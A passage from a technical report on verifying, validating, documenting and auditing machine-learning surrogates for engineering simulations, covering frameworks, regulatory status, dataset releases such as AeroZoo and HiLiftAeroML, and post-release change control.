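| Drift | Mostly new | Recheck a sample of recent predictions |

NASA already scores the data behind a model, but training data is still a mostly new kind of evidence because a surrogate depends on data far more than a simulation does. NASA's top score for data requires every value to be traceable to the real system, so a surrogate trained only on simulations would probably reach level 3 at best.

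Published studies often leave out how the model was tuned. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited papers on machine learning in environmental research. Only 19.6% of those papers used a formal method to choose the model's settings, and another 25.7% used trial and error.

Drift is a change in a model's accuracy in use after its release. The physics of airflow around a car does not change, so drift in a surrogate comes from changes in how people use it or in the solver it was trained on. Designers may move on to shapes unlike the training cases, or the simulation team may improve its turbulence model, so that the surrogate reproduces results the solver no longer gives.

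### Frameworks written for learned models

The fullest set of recommendations for learned models in engineering comes from Jakeman and colleagues, who adapted existing verification and validation practice. Their 16 recommendations are:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | 1. Specify prior knowledge and the model's purpose. 2. Specify the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and application. 3. Select the quantities of interest carefully. 4. Select and document the model's structure. |
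| Verification | 5. Test the code on idealized problems. 6. Test accuracy on realistic benchmarks. |
| Validation | 7. Calibrate probabilistically. 8. Validate against the requirements of the purpose. 9. Quantify the uncertainty of predictions. |
| Continuous credibility building | 10. Document the data and their effect on the model. 11. Document data processing. 12. Measure sensitivity to training choices and randomness. 13. Document how the settings were selected. 14. Test the software and make the work reproducible. 15. Compare the model with alternatives. 16. Explain how the model arrives at its predictions. |

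In Recommendation 7, Jakeman and colleagues prefer Bayesian calibration to finding the single best fit to measurements. Bayesian calibration gives a probability distribution for each unknown input, such as the friction beneath a glacier, so the forecast can include that uncertainty.

The list has no levels, so a team still needs something like V&V 40 to decide how thoroughly to address each item. None of the 16 items is devoted to choosing the test split, although Jakeman and colleagues require independent test data throughout. They ask for validation mainly in studies that make a claim about a specific application. A paper that introduces a new type of network can reasonably stop at verification, but an engineer who adopts the network also needs to validate it.

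Sandia has adapted its process for simulations to machine-learning models. *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, in Sandia News, describes six questions about a learned model. They are whether the data represent the population, whether the model preserves the necessary physics, whether the software is sound, whether customers can understand an explanation of the results, whether predictions match data kept out of training, and which uncertainties the team can reduce. The process starts with the credibility of the data. Sandia's researchers refined the process on prototype models built from test and experimental data.

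The ten-step pipeline from Lacasa and colleagues is closer to industrial practice. It came from a collaboration between university researchers and Airbus, which set up an internal working group on verification and validation of surrogates for loads and stress. Engineers first build the dataset, split it and train the network. They then analyse the errors, examine which inputs drive the predictions, and look for regions that the data cover badly. The steps form loops, so engineers who find a weakness late return to the data or the training. The researchers applied the pipeline to the fuselage panels described earlier and to a model that predicts whether an aircraft needs inspection after a hard landing.

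One option for the first step of Lacasa and colleagues' pipeline is to treat the training data as uncertain. Engineers give each input and output a 95% interval, then draw several values from each. Five draws for an input and five for its output produce 25 versions of one simulation, all of which would have to stay on the same side of the split. Lacasa and colleagues present the pipeline as a contribution towards certification, and no aviation authority has adopted it as a standard.

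ASME has a subcommittee on verification and validation of machine learning, VVUQ 70, but it has not published a standard or guide. ASME's web page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists the subcommittee but none of its documents among the published and upcoming standards. ASME's March 2026 catalogue doesn't contain one either. The subcommittee was still active that spring, with a meeting scheduled for May (ASME, 2026).

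Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has proposed a framework for learned models that predict physical values. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he objects that most existing frameworks rely on past experience and expert judgement, and may therefore miss kinds of error that nobody has seen before. He starts instead from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asks whether the evidence supports each one. He treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, one in which engineers have knowledge beyond the data. A common framework for both would make it easier to compare a surrogate with the simulation it replaces. Until ASME publishes one, developers have to assemble their own, and Kirsch and colleagues noted in 2024 that evidence for the credibility of surrogates did not yet have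 a standard form.

### What regulators ask for

In Europe, the AI Act is binding law, but the aviation rules that would apply its requirements are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, now at Issue 02. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described Issue 03 as proposed.

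Aviation engineers are writing a matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, under SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which presented a draft in August 2025. The draft was limited to supervised models that stop learning before release, and it excluded software whose failure could have the most severe consequences. The standard is aimed at learned components in aircraft and air-traffic systems, so it does not directly settle how to approve a surrogate that engineers use in the design office.

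Under the US airworthiness regulation 14 CFR 25.307, a manufacturer may use structural analysis to show the strength of a large aircraft only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to run load tests. The rule doesn't mention machine learning, but a new surrogate has little such experience behind it.

In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on the credibility of simulations in medical device submissions. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not stand-alone machine learning. In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI models, which applies only to decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft has seven steps, which begin with the question of interest and the context of use and include writing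 and carrying out a credibility plan. A learned surrogate for the stress in a bone plate therefore falls outside the main scope of both documents, though its maker can still sensibly use V&V 40 to organize the evidence.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactor safety calculations regardless of method. Its rule on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, has long required applicants who use realistic models to compare them with relevant experiments and account for the uncertainties. The same requirement would apply to a surrogate used in such a calculation. The NRC's strategic plan for AI, covering 2023 to 2027, sets goals for the agency's own work and places no requirements on applicants. Kaizer's proposal and the review of uncertainty in nuclear machine learning he wrote with Wu and colleagues are not NRC positions.

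| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, with aviation rules to follow |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard in August 2025 | No |
| 14 CFR 25.307 | US regulation | Yes |
| FDA guidance on simulation (2023) | Final guidance | No |
| FDA guidance on AI for drugs (2025) | Issued as a draft | No |
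| 10 CFR 50.46 | US regulation | Yes |

The binding rules most relevant to engineering surrogates are general ones about the reliability of analysis, and the documents that discuss machine learning in detail are mostly drafts or guidance.

### One surrogate, two uses

Suppose a carmaker has trained a surrogate on 800 simulations to predict the peak stress in a car's roof frame from the shape of the body and the thickness of the parts. The frame fails above 250 MPa.

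In the first use, designers rank 200 early body shapes by predicted stress and send the best ten to the reference simulation. In the second, the carmaker certifies the finished car using the surrogate's stress value, without running a simulation or a physical test.

Both uses score 5 for influence on NASA's scale, because nothing besides the surrogate informs the choice of the ten shapes or supports the certificate. The two uses differ only in their consequences. A bad ranking wastes some simulations or discards a good shape, which is a negligible or minor loss and puts the model in a green or yellow cell. A frame that collapses could kill people, which puts the model in a red cell.

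Running the reference simulation on the finished car would lower the surrogate's influence to 4, and adding plentiful test data from similar frames would lower it to 3, but the surrogate would stay in a red cell either way. Only tests of the actual frame would lower its influence to 2 and move it to a yellow one.

An error can also matter in one use and not the other. If the surrogate underpredicts every frame by 25 MPa, it still ranks the shapes correctly. But if the simulation gives 265 MPa for the finished frame, the surrogate gives 240 MPa, and the carmaker certifies a frame that should fail.

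A reasonable plan for each use might look like this:

| Evidence | Ranking early shapes | Replacing the stress calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference simulations | Same mesh and settings throughout, with one grid study | Grid error estimated and included in the safety margin |
| Held-out test | Share of pairs in the right order, on unfamiliar body shapes | At least 59 random cases, none underpredicted by more than a limit set in advance |
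| Physical measurements | None yet | Load tests on frames that cover the intended range |
| Prediction intervals | Optional | Calibrated, with coverage tested near the 250 MPa limit |
| Outside the domain | Show a warning | Withhold the prediction and run the simulation |
| Review | A colleague | Independent engineers who can rerun the tests |

Some industry documents already allow for the lighter use. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), from the German industry association prostep ivip, labels level 1 of its scale "Trend", which fairly describes what a ranking provides. For carmakers, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) also covers tools used during development, but it contains no mandatory requirements.

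The surrogate may not be worth using for certification, because the held-out test alone takes at least 59 simulations. A carmaker with one frame to certify would do better to simulate that frame on a few meshes. Even if the 800 training simulations already exist, the surrogate saves simulations only if the carmaker has to check more variants than it needs test cases. An airliner's fuselage is a better candidate for a surrogate, because engineers check many panels under many loads.

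### The paperwork objection

Critics of such frameworks can argue that they reward documents over accuracy. A team can write a plan, record each decision and fill in every row of a table while its surrogate remains poor. For example, the leak detector that scored 100% would have passed a check for testing on held-out data, even though its training and test data came from the same recordings. If managers require a certain level, teams also have a reason to choose the easiest evidence that earns it.

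Language models may soon make this problem worse, because they can produce tidy documents quickly. They may also help with checking. The programme of ASME's 2026 symposium includes a talk by NASA researchers on using language models to assess the credibility of simulations and their adherence to NASA's standards, though checking adherence still means checking documents.

Jakeman and colleagues accept part of the objection and say they did not want to create a rigid checklist. The best reply is that records let other people find mistakes. Suleiman and colleagues could explain the leak detector's score only because they could reconstruct how the earlier study had split its data. For its top level of technical review, NASA requires independent reviewers to reproduce the validation results, which neat paperwork can't satisfy if the results are wrong.

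The wording of each item also matters. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend evidence that relates to the conditions a system will meet. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. The leak detector's checklist would improve in the same way if "tested on held-out data", which the faulty study satisfies, were replaced with "tested on air and water speeds absent from the training data". That test would have exposed the fault.

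## Documentation that lets others reproduce and audit the model

A reviewer can find mistakes in a surrogate only if its developers have kept the right files. Which files are needed depends on whether the reviewer wants to recompute the published scores from stored predictions, rerun the trained model, retrain it, or repeat the study with new data.

### Four ways to check a published result

The files in this table accumulate, so someone who retrains the model also needs the files for rerunning it and for recomputing its scores.

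| What the outsider does | What it can expose | What the developers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputes the scores | Arithmetic mistakes, or an average that hides a few very bad cases | Raw predictions and reference values for every test case, split lists, metric code |
| Reruns the trained model | Published predictions that the released model doesn't produce | Weights, test inputs, preprocessing code and constants, software environment |
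| Retrains the model | A lucky seed, an undocumented step | Training and tuning data, training code, seeds, full tuning record |
| Repeats the study with new data | Results that hold only for the original cases | Solver version and settings, mesh settings, the rule for choosing designs, raw and failed simulations, applicability domain, known failures |

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose a developer accidentally includes ten of the test cars in the training set. An outsider who recomputes the scores or reruns the model will still get exactly the published error. They can find the mistake only by retraining the model from the published split lists, comparing those lists with the files the program actually loaded, or testing the model on new cars.

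Anyone reproducing the results also needs to know how close a match to expect. Recomputed scores should agree to the last stored digit, and a rerun model should differ only by rounding. A retrained network will differ by more. ISLA's six training runs on AeroZoo had an average velocity error of 8.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so a seventh run would be consistent with them at the 95% level if its error fell between about 7.6% and 8.8%. With new data, the expected difference also includes variation from sampling different cars. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between cars, the average over 59 old cars and the average over 30 new ones can differ by 0.9 points.

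### Recording the simulations and the training

Repeating a simulation requires the solver's settings as well as its name and version. When Sharpe and colleagues halved the time-step limit in one AeroZoo case, the mean velocity changed by 0.46% of the inlet speed. In simpler, steady versions of four other cases, replacing the second-order scheme for transporting momentum with a first-order one changed the velocity in the wake by 1.8% to 8.9%. Stopping and restarting a run changed the velocity by only 0.009%. Developers should archive the complete settings files, since a summary in a paper may omit a setting that affects the results.

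In their short airfoil paper, Kirsch and colleagues report the solver release, the number of cells, the turbulence settings, the constants used to scale the Reynolds number and drag, the size of the network and the three data splits they tried. However, they give the distance from the wing to the outer boundary of the mesh only as more than ten chord lengths. That distance affects the computed lift and drag, so someone repeating the simulations from the paper would have to choose a value.

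Training has similar hidden settings. Sharpe and colleagues trained GeoTransolver on unscaled data in metres and metres per second, and its mean velocity error was 47.5% when the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) fell smoothly and 112.8% when it fell in steps. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap is too large to treat the schedule as a minor detail. The number format mattered much less for a version trained on scaled data, whose tuning error was 15.7% with 32-bit numbers and 16.1% with 16-bit ones.

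Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers also keep the unprocessed data and explain how they handled missing or abnormal results, since removing a failed run can produce a different model than interpolating its values. They also recommend preserving the processing scripts in a trusted repository and, ideally, depositing the full datasets in one that provides permanent identifiers. They consider public code insufficient without the data, trained weights, software versions and instructions for reproducing the results.

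One way to organise this evidence is to attach it to each simulation. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes that every training case include the model that produced it, the factors outside that model that may have affected it, the result, and a verification and validation record. A developer could then, for example, exclude all cases with a poor mesh check without reopening the solver files. Wilke's proposal is a perspective, not a tested system, but AeroZoo already implements part of it. Each case's folder contains the problem as posed before meshing, the run history and the results of the checks.

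### Datasheets, model cards and REFORMS

Machine-learning researchers have developed several standard forms for documenting data, models and studies. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes a datasheet for each dataset, modeled on those that accompany electronic components. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposes a short report on each trained model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor et al., 2024) is a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning to support scientific claims.

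| | Datasheet | Model card | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A dataset | A trained model | A study |
| Contents | Motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution, maintenance | Model details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, metrics, evaluation and training data, results, ethical considerations, caveats | Study goals, reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics and uncertainty, limits on generalisation |
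| Main purpose | Help people decide whether a dataset suits their task | Discourage unsuitable uses and show how accuracy varies between groups | Help authors and reviewers avoid common errors |
| Gaps for a physics surrogate | Numerical error of each simulation, which fields a model may use | Accuracy of the reference simulation, limits of the applicability domain | Grid studies, separate comparisons with simulation and measurement, changes after release |

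Each form works for surrogates with some adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that affect people, and wanted developers to report accuracy separately for different demographic groups. For a surrogate, the equivalent groups are flow regimes. A model card for the GeoTransolver trained on all of HiLiftAeroML's angles of attack should give its surface-pressure error on unseen flap settings separately at 4, 12 and 22 degrees, where the errors were 3.6%, 2.7% and 8.6%.

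Developers can also fill in these forms vaguely. A datasheet could describe the collection process as "CFD simulation", which gives the reader nothing to check. AeroZoo's datasheet is much more specific. It covers all seven of Gebru's headings and gives the solver, the dates, the 8.1 million solver core-hours, the source and licence of the borrowed shapes, and the number of failed runs. It also states that the data contain no time histories or wind-tunnel measurements. Kirsch and colleagues made a datasheet for their much smaller airfoil dataset, so smaller projects can use the form too.

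REFORMS comes closest to a surrogate developer's concerns because it deals directly with leakage and with whether the test data match the claim. None of its 32 questions cover the error between the simulation and reality, so a team could answer them all well for a surrogate whose reference simulations were 10% wrong. The team would also need to report the results of its grid study and its validation.

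### What HiLiftAeroML released

HiLiftAeroML has a careful but incomplete release. Ashton and colleagues published the airliner simulations, the list of cases in every split and the program that generated the lists. They trained separate networks for the surface and the surrounding air, so their results for 23 combinations of network design and split come from 46 networks. The companion release contains all 46, with their settings, split selections and the normalisation constants for the surface networks. It also records a hash of each network file, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file does, so users can confirm that they have the right version.

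The release includes a program that recomputes the published scores on an ordinary processor. For each test case, it reads two stored sums, one of squared errors and one of squared true values, and computes the relative L2 error from them. Ashton and colleagues ran the program on all 8,142 evaluations, and the results matched the recorded averages. An outsider can use the same sums to find the worst cases, average the cases differently or calculate a bootstrap interval.

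The sums can't reveal a mistake made before they were calculated, such as a wrong unit in the predictions or wrong areas on the surface. To find one, an auditor would need the prediction at every point, which Ashton and colleagues did not store when they scored the models. With about 140 million surface points and 230 million air points per case, the full set of predictions would take up roughly 48 terabytes, compared with 67 terabytes for the dataset itself. A practical compromise is to store full predictions for a few randomly chosen cases.

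An outsider who wants to rerun the networks on the test cases will find that the package lacks some of the final programs for running them, the core of the evaluation program and a complete record of the software environment. Ashton and colleagues know the framework version and the name of the software container, but they say that these don't establish that every run used the same supporting libraries. Their download instructions specify a fixed dataset version, but some training runs may have used a different one. They evaluated each result twice and got identical averages, which is evidence that the program is stable but is not an independent check.

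Their published computing times show why outsiders are much more likely to check the arithmetic than to repeat the study:

| Task | GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) |
|---|---|
| Recompute the scores | None |
| Rerun the networks on all test cases | About 1,550, estimated from timings on one aircraft shape |
| Train the networks again | 52,170 for 44 full training runs |
| Simulate the whole dataset again | About 836,000, including some extra shapes used in development |

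A smaller check could use 59 new cases. At the average of 432 GPU-hours per simulation, they would take about 25,000 GPU-hours, half as much as the retraining.

The release notes also show the value of listing known faults. About 1.2 million of the 419 billion rows of data for the surrounding air contain only zeros, and Ashton and colleagues publish their locations and a rule for removing them. These rows make up only about three in a million, but their errors are large because a pressure of zero means a vacuum, which is below the surrounding air pressure by about 36 times the flow's dynamic pressure. If a typical test case had a proportional share of these rows and the scorer left them in, GeoTransolver's air-pressure error would rise from 5% to about 7%, and anyone who had missed the note could conclude that the published score was wrong.

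### AeroZoo's rules for inputs and splits

Two teams can use the same dataset and the same split but give their models different information. To prevent this, Sharpe and colleagues assign every item in an AeroZoo case to one of six roles:

| Role | Example | May a model use it to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Shape of the boundaries, inlet velocity, viscosity | Yes |
| Query | Points where the user wants the flow | Yes |
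| Target | Velocity, pressure and wall friction | No |
| Weight | Volume of each mesh cell | No, only in training and scoring |
| Fact | Case identity, whether the average flow had settled | No |
| Scale | Official reference length and speed | No, only in scoring |

A model may compute any quantity from one case's inputs, including a length scale, but Sharpe and colleagues withhold the official reference length because choosing it takes human judgement. Engineers can base a wing's Reynolds number on its span or its front-to-back length, and a model given the chosen length would learn the dataset's convention along with the physics.

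Even when the data are labeled, a model can take a shortcut by inferring the wind direction from the density of the permitted query points. Sharpe and colleagues therefore also allow an evaluation in which the model predicts each point separately, using only the boundaries, and ask developers to report which method they used.

Others can check AeroZoo's hashed splits equally well. The developers apply the hash function SHA-256 to a fixed seed, the split's name and a code for the body's geometry, so anyone with those three inputs can repeat the assignment. A list drawn with an ordinary random-number generator, as in HiLiftAeroML, also works if the developers publish it, but redrawing it after adding new shapes could move old cases from one set to another.

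A team that splits its data by hashing can still try many seeds and keep the split with the best score, so it should publish the seed before training. Hashing also leaves the set sizes slightly to chance. AeroZoo's random split assigned 816 of the 4,360 planned cases to the test set. Of these, 716 finished and 515 had a settled average flow. The headline scores therefore describe 63% of the planned test cases, which readers can work out because Sharpe and colleagues published all three numbers.

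The AeroZoo paper lists what developers should report with a score, including the dataset version and its hash, the number of cases used, any cases removed, any input outside the rules and the number of training runs. The full scoring code was not yet available when the paper was published, so outsiders could get AeroZoo's data but not its complete scoring program. HiLiftAeroML's package had a scoring program but lacked some of what was needed to make new predictions.

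### How complete published records are

The review of environmental machine-learning papers cited by Jakeman and colleagues suggests that many developers don't document their tuning. In that review, 19.6% of papers used a formal tuning method, 25.7% used trial and error, and more than half reported neither. Some of those teams may have kept the default settings, and others may have tuned without reporting it, so their test scores can't be interpreted properly.

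The same review found that 37.8% of papers did not compare their model with any other machine-learning model, and 44.6% compared it with only one. These papers come from environmental research, and many don't involve surrogates for simulations, so the percentages may not apply to aerodynamics or structures.

Records of the data are also often incomplete. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, compared 20 recent surrogate studies from different fields with a proposed standard workflow. Most of the studies stored their data in field-specific formats, with little standardisation or descriptive information, though the sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Semenova recommends widely used file formats, such as HDF5 for engineering data, with descriptions stored in the file. A common format would make the data easier to open but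 wouldn't recover details that were never recorded, such as mesh settings.

Unsuccessful attempts are published even less often. Jakeman and colleagues cite McGreivy and Hakim's finding that 94.8% of 232 abstracts on machine learning for fluid equations reported only positive results. If failures are seldom published, an outsider who can't reproduce a result can't easily find out whether others have had the same trouble.

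In their leak-detection study, Suleiman and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result, but they lacked the labels for six of the 15 operating conditions. They had to infer those labels, which made their estimate of the accuracy less certain. A small file listing the conditions would have removed that uncertainty.

### Auditing confidential models

Engineering companies often can't publish their designs or their simulations. An independent tester can still check a surrogate without either side seeing the other's files. Suppose a carmaker wants to buy a drag surrogate from a software company:

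1. The carmaker simulates 59 of its own designs and writes down the error measure and the pass mark.
2. It computes a hash of the test file and sends only the hash to the software company.
3. The software company freezes its model, including the preprocessing, and sends a hash of the package to the carmaker.
4. Both send the files themselves to the tester, who checks them against the hashes.
5. The tester runs the model on the test inputs, scores it and reports only the results that both sides agreed to share.

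The hashes prevent either side from quietly changing its files after learning the result. The carmaker should add a long random number to the test file before hashing it, because otherwise a company that knew the file's format could sometimes guess its contents. For example, a file holding a single drag coefficient between 0.2000 and 0.4000 would have only 2,001 possible values, and a computer could hash them all in a moment.

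A hash proves only that a file is unchanged. The simulations in it may still be poor, and the software company may have trained on cars similar to those in the test. Comparing hashes of the training and test shapes would find exact copies, but moving a wing mirror by a millimetre would produce a different hash. The tester therefore needs access to the shapes themselves to find near-duplicates.

Companies can also let an auditor inspect a sample of their training data. The company publishes a hash of each simulation file, the auditor, not the company, picks files at random, and the company has to produce those exact files. If 10% of the simulations have a fault that the auditor would recognise, a random sample of 29 files has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty file.

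Releasing a trained model may reveal its training data even if the data are withheld. An ordinary Gaussian process makes predictions from the stored training inputs and a vector α = K⁻¹y, so anyone with the complete model can calculate the original outputs as y = Kα. A company that needs to keep such data secret should host the model itself and let customers query it instead of giving them the file.

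An independent test of this kind involves rerunning the model and testing it on new data, but it does not show whether anyone could train the model again. It is also unavailable for public benchmarks, because every developer can look at the test cases. Ashton and colleagues ask users to evaluate on the HiLiftAeroML test set only once, but nobody can enforce that.

### Changes after release

A record describes one version of a surrogate, and any change can make part of it out of date. The team should decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires:

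| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New hardware, number format or software library | Compare new predictions with stored ones for a fixed set of inputs |
| Retraining on the same data | Held-out accuracy, symmetry and unit checks, interval coverage, run-time warning limits |
| New training data | Everything required after retraining, plus a check for leakage between the sets and new test cases for any new region |
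| New solver version or mesh | Grid study and comparison with measurements, then everything required after retraining |
| Correction to the metric code | Recompute the scores of all versions from stored predictions |
| New use | Decide whether the old test cases and measurements still represent the cases in use |

For a solver update, the team can run about 20 old designs with both versions and compare the results. If the new version gives drag values 1.8% higher on average and the increase barely varies between designs, the old surrogate will still rank designs correctly, but its absolute values will be too low. If the average change is 0.1% but individual designs move up or down by 2%, the ranking may be wrong, even though the average change is smaller.

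Mixing simulations from both solver versions in one training set can also produce predictions that match neither version. Suppose the old solver gives a car a drag coefficient of 0.300 and the new one gives 0.306. A network without the solver version as an input can't match both values. If it is trained on equal numbers of each with a squared-error loss, its prediction will tend towards 0.303. The team can add the solver version as an input or rerun the old cases with the new solver.

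AeroZoo's move from version 1.2 to 1.3 is a good example of limiting retests. The developers closed gaps in the boundary meshes of 3,396 cases but left the flow data, cell volumes and splits byte-identical. Scores for the flow inside the enclosures carry over, but predictions of surface forces need to be scored on version 1.3. Under the project's numbering rules, a release that only adds cases is a point release and moves no case between splits, while a change to the simulation method, the file structure or the planned set of cases requires a new minor version. Failed cases keep their places in the splits, so finishing one later doesn't disturb the others.

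Partial corrections need particular care. In six HiLiftAeroML cases, Ashton and colleagues replaced the average forces from the solver's log with forces calculated from the released surface data. They published both the old and new values and warned that the uncertainty columns still describe the old ones. A user who missed the warning could apply the old uncertainty to a corrected force.

### A one-page record for a drag surrogate

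The team should also write a one-page summary, because engineers who use a surrogate every day won't read its whole archive. This example describes an imaginary surrogate with invented values (one drag count is 0.0001).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, with a named engineer responsible; review after one year or any solver update |
| Use | Ranking saloon and estate bodies in early design; not for published drag figures |
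| Reference simulation | Steady flow, one turbulence model, 40 million cells; grid convergence index 1.5% |
| Simulations | 600 planned, each a different body; 548 finished, 31 failed in meshing, 21 ran out of time |
| Split | Random: 400 training, 60 tuning, 29 calibration, 59 test |
| Tuning | 48 settings compared on the tuning set, all listed in the log |
| Training | Five seeds; standard deviation between runs 2 counts on the tuning set; released seed fixed in advance |
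| Test | Scored once; mean absolute error 24 counts, bias +2, largest error 78; limit set in advance at 90 |
| Intervals | Prediction ± 71 counts, nominal 95%; covered 58 of 59 test cases |
| Measurements | Three cars in a wind tunnel: simulation 2.5%, 2.6% and 3.1% too low; surrogate 2.1%, 2.9% and 3.4% too low |
| Domain | Ride height 104 to 160 mm, speed 100 to 140 km/h, closed windows |
| Known failures | Roof racks: drag up to 400 counts too low on four trial cars |
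| Changes since 2.0 | 90 estate cars added; new test set; intervals recalibrated |
| Files | Locations and hashes of the simulations, split lists, weights, predictions, code and software environment |

The 59 successes on this page support the claim that the surrogate is within 90 counts of the simulation for at least 95% of similar cars. But the simulation itself was about 3% below the wind tunnel, or roughly 80 counts for a car with a drag coefficient of 0.300, so its error is a larger obstacle to predicting absolute drag than the surrogate's average error of 24 counts. The team planned ride heights from 100 mm, but an engineer reading the log would find that 38 of the 52 missing runs were below 104 mm, where none finished. That explains the lower limit of the domain.

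The stored predictions can reveal problems that don't appear on the page. Suppose an auditor sorts the 59 test cars by body style and finds that the surrogate overpredicts the 34 saloons by 18 counts on average and underpredicts the 25 estates by 20. The two errors nearly cancel, so the bias reported on the page is only +2. But the carmaker bought the surrogate to rank the two styles against each other, and in that ranking the errors would give estates an average advantage of 38 counts over saloons.
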